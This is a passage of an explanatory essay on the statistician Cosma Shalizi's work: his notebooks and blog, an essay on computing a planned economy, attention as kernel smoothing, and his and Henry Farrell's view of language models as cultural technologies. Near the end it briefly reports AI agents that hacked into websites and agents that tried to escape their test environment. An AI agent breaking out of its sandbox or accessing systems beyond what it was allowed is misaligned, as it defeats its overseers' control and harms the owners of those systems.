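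Three weeks later, he announced a new course that treats generative AI as statistics. *Course Announcement* (2025) describes language models as Markov models that use a long stretch of earlier text, and says their makers fit them by maximum likelihood, the method he had recommended for power laws. Students begin with data compression and simple Markov chains, then move on to neural networks and image generators. They may use AI on assignments only if they acknowledge it and hand in a complete transcript. Shankar Bhamidi, who taught a similar graduate course at the University of North Carolina (2026), credited Shalizi's materials as one of the two main models for his course.

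### The notebooks

Shalizi found the Web in early 1994, and in *What Good Are Notebooks?* (2004) he calls it perhaps the most valuable thing he got out of studying high-energy physics. That September, he wanted to write a program to pick out the posts that would interest him on Usenet, a network of discussion groups. He never wrote it, as he says in *30 Years of Notebooks* (2024), but he made a list of keywords for it and, for reasons he no longer remembers, expanded them into short essays and reading lists. He put these online in October 1994, when he was a twenty-year-old graduate student.

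The notebooks were a single huge file until March 1995, when he split them by subject because the few people who had read it all urged him to. Each is a simple web page that typically combines remarks, recommended works and things to read. According to *Frequently Asked Questions about the Notebooks*, he has read the books he recommends from cover to cover, with a few marked exceptions. He also describes many of the notebooks there as little more than placeholders. The index of *Notebooks* lists the most recently edited first, so in October 2026 a page on random point processes came just below one on science fiction. The edit dates are a rough guide at best, since well over a hundred notebooks are dated to the same minute on 21 April 2025.

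He doubts that the notebooks were a good use of his time. Some grew into papers, but many more that he meant to turn into papers never did. He finds the lists of works he has read more useful than the lists of works he hasn't, most of which he knows he will never read. He keeps the notebooks going partly because he has built them into the way he works, and he hopes they are "a cheap and harmless vice".

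### Three-Toed Sloth

The blog seems to date from 2003, because an index of posts about himself places "Ten Years of Sloth" between his reviews of 2012 and 2013. Many posts open with an "attention conservation notice", which gives reasons not to read on. In the one on the generative AI course, he describes the course as "in a discipline you don't study at a university you don't attend". Readers credited him with the device, but in *Acknowledgments* (2012) he traced it to a mailing list run by the science-fiction writer Bruce Sterling.

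Shalizi's reading lists, "Books to Read While the Algae Grow in Your Fur", each cover whatever he finished in a month. He warns readers that he has no taste. The reviews run from a sentence to several pages. In the March 2025 list, he explained the method of *Analytic Combinatorics*, a mathematics text he had spent a year working through with pencil and paper, and recommended a comic-book *Beowulf* set in an American suburb.

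He often reviews a book by testing its main claim. The classicist Eric Havelock argued in *Preface to Plato* that the early Greeks learned their society's practical and moral knowledge by surrendering to oral epics, almost as if under hypnosis. In a January 2025 review, Shalizi objects that anthropologists have studied many societies without writing, some with elaborate poetry, and have found nothing of the sort. He also argues that Homer is useless as an encyclopedia, because nobody could learn from the *Iliad* how to load a ship, which is one of Havelock's favourite examples. Shalizi accepts that literacy changed how the Greeks thought, but not Havelock's account of how it did so.

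In 2026 he resolved to post more of his unfinished research. In *Statistical Complexity of Link Prediction* (2026), he recalls two graduate-school mentors, "G." and "C." (the initials fit Griffeath and Crutchfield), who answered new ideas by pulling old, unpublished notes on the same subject from a filing cabinet. This irritated him as a student, but he now had a large directory of partly finished projects himself. The fragment he posted that day, two pages from 2004, tried to extend statistical complexity to predicting who is connected to whom in a network.

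### Can a computer plan an economy?

In 2012 the group blog Crooked Timber held a seminar on *Red Plenty*, Francis Spufford's novel about Soviet economists who hoped to plan production mathematically. Shalizi contributed *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, an essay of more than 7,800 words. One of the novel's characters is based on Leonid Kantorovich, a pioneer of linear programming. This method finds the quantities of goods that maximise a weighted total of output without using more cotton, labour or machine time than is available. To use it, planners would need the weights, a full inventory of resources and an accurate account of what every factory can do. People have reasons to lie about the last two, and Shalizi sees no good mathematical remedy. He also asks whether planners who had all this information could do the calculations.

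For n quantities, m constraints and a permitted error of ε, the best guarantee he knew of was a number of arithmetic steps proportional to

(m + n)^(3/2) × n² × log(1/ε).

If the number of constraints grows in proportion to the number of quantities, the work grows as n^3.5. A problem twice as large takes about 11 times as long to solve, and one a thousand times as large takes about 30 billion times as long.

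The Soviet Union had about 12 million distinct products in 1983. In 2012 a good program on a desktop computer could handle that many variables in a few minutes, but Shalizi assumed it would take only one second. The plan also has to account for location, since a coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so the same coat in two cities counts as two goods. With a thousand locations there are 12 billion quantities, and even if 12 million take only one second, computing a single plan takes 30 billion seconds, or about a thousand years.

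Accepting a rougher plan hardly helps, because computing time grows only with the logarithm of the precision. Loosening the allowed error from one part in a million to one in a thousand would still leave 500 years of computation. The economists in the novel want to compute only the right prices and let firms trade at them, but as far as Shalizi knew, finding those prices was just as hard. Faster computers would help eventually, but a 30-billionfold speed-up would take about 35 doublings, or half a century if the historical pace continued.

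A more promising objection is that the formula covers the hardest linear programs, and an economy might have some structure that makes its plan easier to compute. If the economy split into unrelated sectors, planners could solve each separately. Shalizi replied that it doesn't split, because every sector draws on the same limited supply of labour. But there could still be subtler shortcuts, such as exploiting the fact that most products use only a few of the millions of possible inputs. The thousand-year estimate also depends heavily on the exponent. If the work grew like n^2.5, computing the same plan would take one year.

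His other arguments don't depend on that figure. In a linear program, half the output needs half the resources, but a flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs a crew and fuel however few passengers it carries. Fixed costs like these make the problem much harder, and no known general method solves it efficiently. Even with unlimited computing power, someone would have to choose the weights for billions of goods, deciding, for example, how many towels a nappy is worth. Citizens could vote on a summary of the plan, but officials would have to fill in the details, and those choices involve values too.

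Shalizi was also unwilling to leave everything to markets. He grants that producers learn from markets what people will buy, without anyone having to keep track of it all, and he knew of no proposed substitute that did this as well. But markets respond only to demand backed by money, so in practice "the whims of the rich matter more than the needs of the poor". He blames this on inequality rather than on exchange itself, and would like people to have roughly comparable amounts to spend. Markets also work badly for health care and information, and fixed costs encourage monopoly. Even in capitalist economies, much of the work is done outside markets, within firms where managers give orders. He illustrates this with an image from Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, in which a visitor from Mars sees firms as green areas and market transactions as red lines between them, and most of the view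 is green.

He concluded that planning can work within limited domains, such as a firm, where profit supplies a single clear goal. Outside those domains, he wanted people to use each of markets, public provision, democratic votes and expert judgement to correct the failures of the others, and to expect many of these experiments to fail. In another Crooked Timber piece, on the political theorists Jack Knight and James Johnson, Shalizi explained that this is because nobody can know in advance which institution will suit a given problem.

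The essay won second place in a science-blogging competition and drew more than 154 comments on Crooked Timber, some of them from Spufford. A blogger named Edenbaum complained that society needs a better-educated public, not smarter "masters of the universe". Shalizi answered that he must have failed badly to make himself clear if Edenbaum expected him to disagree. The essay's ending supports him, since he denies there that anyone can hand such problems over to "the wise academicians, or even to their computers".

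## How does he understand large language models and the Singularity?

The Singularity is a supposed moment when machines surpass human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee. In a short blog post, *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), Shalizi wrote that it had already happened. He identified it with the industrial revolution, which he said "was over by the close of 1918". The post also described markets and bureaucracies as vast calculating machines that nobody designed to be kind, two years before his essay on economic planning.

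He called this a "semi-crank pet notion" and defended it with a checklist. According to Shalizi, the long nineteenth century had everything that people expect from the Singularity:

- technology that grew exponentially, but so unpredictably that even geniuses could not extrapolate it far
- a disorienting change in how people lived, thought and organised themselves
- the end of age-old limits of distance and time
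- an embrace of the fusion of people and machines
- huge, inhuman systems for processing information and controlling people, namely markets and bureaucracies
- a relentless drive in those systems to expand.

The list suits the nineteenth century, but it leaves out what Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who made the idea famous, thought was the main point. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that the upheaval would come from something more intelligent than a human designing something more intelligent still, in less time, in a process that reinforces itself. He wrote that "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", and that without it there would only be a glut of technical riches. Four months before Shalizi's post, in *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) specifically said that the Singularity would be qualitatively different from the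 industrial revolution, because the most intelligent players afterward would be beyond human understanding.

Vinge allowed that a large computer network might "wake up", together with its users, as a superhuman intelligence. Shalizi says that markets and bureaucracies "are not even intelligent, as we experience intelligence", so a market would not qualify, though it is also a network of people that works out things none of them could alone. By Vinge's definition, then, the industrial revolution was not a Singularity. It better fits an older use of the word. Vinge quotes a recollection of the mathematician John von Neumann, who in the 1950s spoke of accelerating technology approaching a "singularity" beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. Vinge thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind. Shalizi makes a good case in his post that ordinary progress can be that disruptive,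 but his argument has no bearing on whether machines will outthink people.

Henry Farrell, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, became Shalizi's main collaborator on AI. In *Understanding AI as a social technology*, Farrell (2025) dropped the end date of 1918 and described a "Slow Singularity" that is still going on, with AI as its latest stage. The two had already applied the idea to chatbots in the *Economist* in June 2023. A popular drawing had shown the software that runs chatbots as a shoggoth, one of H. P. Lovecraft's shapeless monsters, behind a smiling mask, as Farrell (2023) explains in *Shoggoths amongst us*. He and Shalizi replied that markets and states are shoggoths too, and that people have lived among them for centuries.

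### Attention as kernel smoothing

A large language model (LLM) is a statistical model of text, fitted to a very large body of writing, that can generate new text. Shalizi had read the 2017 paper behind the current design several times and could follow the mathematics, but he could not see what the step called "attention" was supposed to do. In March 2023 he recognized it as a method statisticians had been using since 1964, and he wrote it up "in a fit of irritation" in a notebook, *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"* (2023).

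They call it kernel smoothing, which means predicting a value by averaging known values, with more weight on those observed at similar points. If the values at the points x_1, …, x_n are y_1, …, y_n, the prediction at a new point x_0 is

Σ_i y_i K(x_i, x_0) / Σ_j K(x_j, x_0),

where the kernel K is a function that is larger when its two arguments are more alike. Dividing by the sum makes the weights add up to one.

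An LLM represents each word, or piece of a word, as a list of numbers x_i. At the word x_0, the attention step computes

Σ_i v_i exp(q·k_i/√d) / Σ_j exp(q·k_j/√d).

Here q = W_1 x_0 is the "query", k_i = W_2 x_i are the "keys", v_i = W_3 x_i are the "values", and d is the length of the query. The model learns the matrices W_1, W_2 and W_3 in training. If K(x_i, x_0) is exp(q·k_i/√d) and y_i is v_i, the two formulas are identical.

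Dive into Deep Learning's *Queries, Keys, and Values* has an example with single numbers, which scores each key by minus its squared distance from the query. If the query is 4, and the keys 2 and 5 have the values 10 and 20, the scores are −4 and −1. The weights are then e^−4/(e^−4 + e^−1) ≈ 0.05 and 0.95, and the result is about 19.5. Shalizi objects to the name "attention" partly because human attention is selective, while this procedure gives some weight to everything. He later found that Tsai and colleagues had published the equivalence in 2019, and he credits them with it.

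The likeness to kernel smoothing covers only one of an LLM's many steps. A statistician smooths observed outcomes, using a kernel they chose. An LLM smooths over the text it is given, not over its training data, which it doesn't keep. It learns both the kernel and the numbers that represent each word. Smoothing also ignores word order. At the word "today", a single smoothing step gives the same result for "dog bites man today" and "man bites dog today", so designers have to add information about each word's position. The model runs several smoothers side by side, passes their combined output through a small neural network, and repeats the whole unit many times. The smoothing formula alone can't explain the final output. Shalizi agrees, and says that able people worked on kernel methods for years without achieving anything comparable.

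Shalizi would like to know how much of what LLMs achieve depends on neural networks. Lempel–Ziv, the compression method behind the program gzip, builds a dictionary of repeated strings, which one can also use to predict text. In theory, with unlimited data, Lempel–Ziv compresses a very wide range of sources as well as any method could. Shalizi has proposed giving it the same text and as much memory as an LLM, then putting the result inside a chatbot. As of December 2024, the closest attempt he had found used ordinary gzip.

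He also points out that an LLM can't exactly represent the even process from his early work, because it is a Markov model with a fixed limit on how far back it looks. Tracking the process takes one bit of memory, to record whether the current block of 1s has an odd or even length so far. Shalizi says he has "no idea" what this means in practice. It may mean little for models that write out their working, since a model that writes "odd" or "even" after each symbol can get the missing bit from its own text at the next step.

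### Card catalogues and traditions

Shalizi's general view of LLMs comes from the cognitive scientist Alison Gopnik, and he calls it Gopnikism. Gopnik regards an LLM as a cultural technology, one that changes how people pass on what they know, as writing, print and libraries did. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, by Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans (*Science*, March 2025), also compares the models to markets and bureaucracies.

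The four researchers give the example of someone who asks a chatbot to help write a cover letter. That person is drawing on thousands of earlier job applicants, millions of other letter writers, and the workers who rated the model's answers during its training. The researchers describe the chatbot's apparent single character as a useful fiction, like Hercules or Peter Rabbit.

They contrast this with an intelligent agent, which perceives a changing world, builds models of it, revises them and sets itself new goals. An LLM estimates which words are likely to follow which, then samples from them. They argue that it makes things up because it has no conception of truth and falsity, and that more data and computing power won't turn it into an agent. They accept that somebody could build an artificial agent one day, since human brains show that it is possible, but thought existing systems were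 very far from it.

The four did not mean any of this to belittle LLMs, which they thought might help transform whole societies, as print and markets had. The literary scholar Ted Underwood describes their view as somewhat more positive than that of researchers who dismiss the models as parrots.

Shalizi was blunter when writing alone. In *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025), he explained that a prompt works by conditioning, with the model producing a sample of the text that would probably follow the prompt. If someone tells it to be an agent, it produces the kind of text that follows a description of an agent, "which is not the same thing". He wrote that LLMs don't reason or plan, and don't have goals even in the way a thermostat does. He thought worrying that they would become uncontrollable intelligences made about as much sense as having "nightmares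 about card catalogs going feral".

In the post, Shalizi also borrows a distinction from the historian Jacques Barzun. Intelligence belongs to individuals and dies with them, while intellect is what a society has stored up, such as the alphabet, which millions of people have learned but could never have invented. Shalizi thinks LLMs offer access to intellect. He also describes how, in January 1956, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had designed a program to prove theorems in logic, but their computer hadn't arrived. They gave index cards with instructions to Simon's wife and three children and some graduate students, who each acted as one component of the program, and it proved the theorems. Shalizi calls this the "primal scene of AI", in which nobody can tell an organisation from an information-processing system.

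He turned these remarks into a five-step argument for a talk at New York University in March 2026, *Aware of All Internet Traditions*. Generative AI retrieves and recombines information, and it does so by formula. Much of human culture is also formulaic, and that does not make it worse. Formulas are traditions. Generative AI is therefore mechanised tradition. In *Cosma Shalizi Is Aware of All Internet Traditions*, Recht (2026) thought one sentence from the talk summed up the conference: "Following a tradition means not having to think for oneself." Conference organiser Leif Weatherby suggested that Shalizi was trying to revive structuralism, which explains culture by its underlying patterns. In a note on the talk, Shalizi said he was still thinking about that.

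The argument explains why LLMs are good at cover letters, but it doesn't show what they can't do, because formulaic writing can still contain something new. Shalizi himself says that scientific papers have a standard layout so that readers can quickly find what they need, which is often a new result.

### What a summary leaves out

In May 2026, Farrell and Shalizi published a long essay about AI as a *social technology*, by which they mean a systematic way of reorganising relations among people. They argued against the idea that AI would soon replace much of the civil service. One of them had asked somebody close to DOGE, Elon Musk's programme of cuts to the American government, whether firing so many experts would harm national security. The person replied that it didn't matter, because human-level AI would arrive in 2026 and most of those jobs would have to go anyway.

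Farrell and Shalizi begin their argument with how little any one person can keep track of. Macaques get by with a rough shared sense of which monkey would beat which in a fight, but a society of millions needs prices, census categories and official statistics. They call all of these *coarse-grainings*, simplified representations that drop most details of something complex and keep some of its main features.

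A coarse-graining always loses information, because a summary that left nothing out would be as unmanageable as the original. Some people gain from what it omits and others lose. Farrell and Shalizi take an example from the historian William Cronon's book on nineteenth-century Chicago, where grain merchants sorted wheat into a few grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect it. Suppose the top grade requires 90% sound kernels. One farmer brings wheat that is 98% sound, and another the same amount at 84%. The grain elevator's owner pays the first farmer the top price and the second a lower one, then mixes the two loads and sells the mixture, which is 91% sound, at the top price. The whole profit comes from detail that the grades leave out. Farmers felt robbed but found it hard to explain how.

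Farrell and Shalizi think an LLM is a coarse-graining of the text it was trained on and will cause similar disputes. Its makers fit it to do well on average, so it gives up accuracy in rare situations to gain accuracy in common ones, and it may give no warning when a situation is rare. Nobody can list everything it leaves out, so the people it treats badly may find it even harder than the farmers did to say what went wrong.

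They expect mixed results from putting LLMs into government. The American armed services use different terms, which can cause serious coordination failures, and an LLM could translate between them. But some of those terms differ because the services work differently, and a smooth translation could hide that. An LLM could also summarise thousands of public comments on a proposed rule. It would report the common complaints well but could easily miss the one comment that describes a problem no official had heard of.

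Some choices have no correct answer for a machine to find. One New Deal agency had to weigh stimulating the economy against helping the unemployed immediately, and no calculation can determine how much of one is worth how much of the other. Shalizi had encountered the same problem in his essay on planning, where somebody had to set a weight for every good.

History supports most of this without any evidence from AI. The comparison between LLMs and people is weaker. Human officials also work from categories and miss unusual cases, especially when they are tired or have a quota to meet. Farrell and Shalizi base their claim that LLMs miss more of these cases mainly on how the models work, though researchers could measure it.

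### Agents and a proof

In August 2025, Farrell could still remark that "even Sam Altman", the head of OpenAI, was playing down talk of human-level AI; *LLMs as cultural technologies* (2025) quotes the passage. A year later, in *How should social science think about AI?* (2026), Farrell called the media discussion "febrile". By then, LLMs were working as agents. In November 2026, the evaluation group METR reported that public models could, half the time, complete tasks with checkable answers that take skilled people up to 27 hours.

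This is hard to reconcile with what Shalizi wrote about thermostats. A programming agent runs a set of tests, changes the code where they fail, and repeats this until they pass. A thermostat does the same with the temperature of a room. The LLM inside the agent may still only continue a text, as Shalizi says, but the whole system, which is what people now use, has at least the kind of goal a thermostat has. The *Science* paper's claim about scale is harder to judge, because developers have changed the models' training as well as their size.

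Shalizi has underestimated LLMs before. In 2023 he wrote that a model had no mechanism for referring from one part of its text to another. After a reader objected, he conceded in January 2024 that attention might be better at this than he had thought.

In October 2026, he and Farrell replied to the enthusiasts in an *Economist* article, *AI agents are self-enacting storybooks of human culture* (Shalizi and Farrell, 2026). They acknowledge that agents have solved major open problems in mathematics and hacked into other people's websites. The opponents they name are the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had likened OpenAI agents that tried to escape their test environment to Philip of Macedon and Alexander the Great, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had written about "accepting the reality of the coming machine god". The storybook is a good image for where agents get their repertoire,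 but it is less reassuring about what they can do with it, since agents that break into servers are still a security problem.

Less than four weeks later, on 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as Aaronson reported on his blog that month. This algebraic relative of the famous P ≠ NP problem had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. In larger tables, too, the two differ only in some plus and minus signs. The determinant of a large table can be computed quickly, but the AI systems proved that the permanent cannot, because the number of additions and multiplications it takes grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

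Nobody had found a proof, so no training text contained one. In May, Farrell and Shalizi had written that statistical models such as LLMs handle anything genuinely novel poorly, which is now wrong as a general claim.

Their statistical argument was never strong enough to support it. A model that gives up accuracy in rare cases to gain it in common ones will do worse on the rare cases than it might have, but it can still do very well on them. A model also doesn't have to imitate its training text. Shalizi himself wrote in a footnote to the card-catalogue post that developers could deliberately make a model learn a different distribution, and he thought the possibilities were huge. One way to do that is to reward a model for correct proofs.

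A narrower argument still holds for cases that nobody can easily check. Both proofs of VP ≠ VNP come in versions for Lean, a program that verifies every logical step, so a system can fail any number of times as long as it succeeds once. An official deciding an unusual benefit claim has no such program, and the claimant may get only one decision. Mathematicians had also stated the VP versus VNP problem exactly, decades earlier. The hard part of reading thousands of public comments is noticing that one of them raises a question nobody has asked.

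The proofs also don't answer the argument about power, which concerns who has the computers rather than how good the mathematics is. Farrell had complained in September 2026 that OpenAI used millions of dollars' worth of computing to overtake an outside mathematician who was working on a major problem, then offered the mathematician help and a share of the credit.
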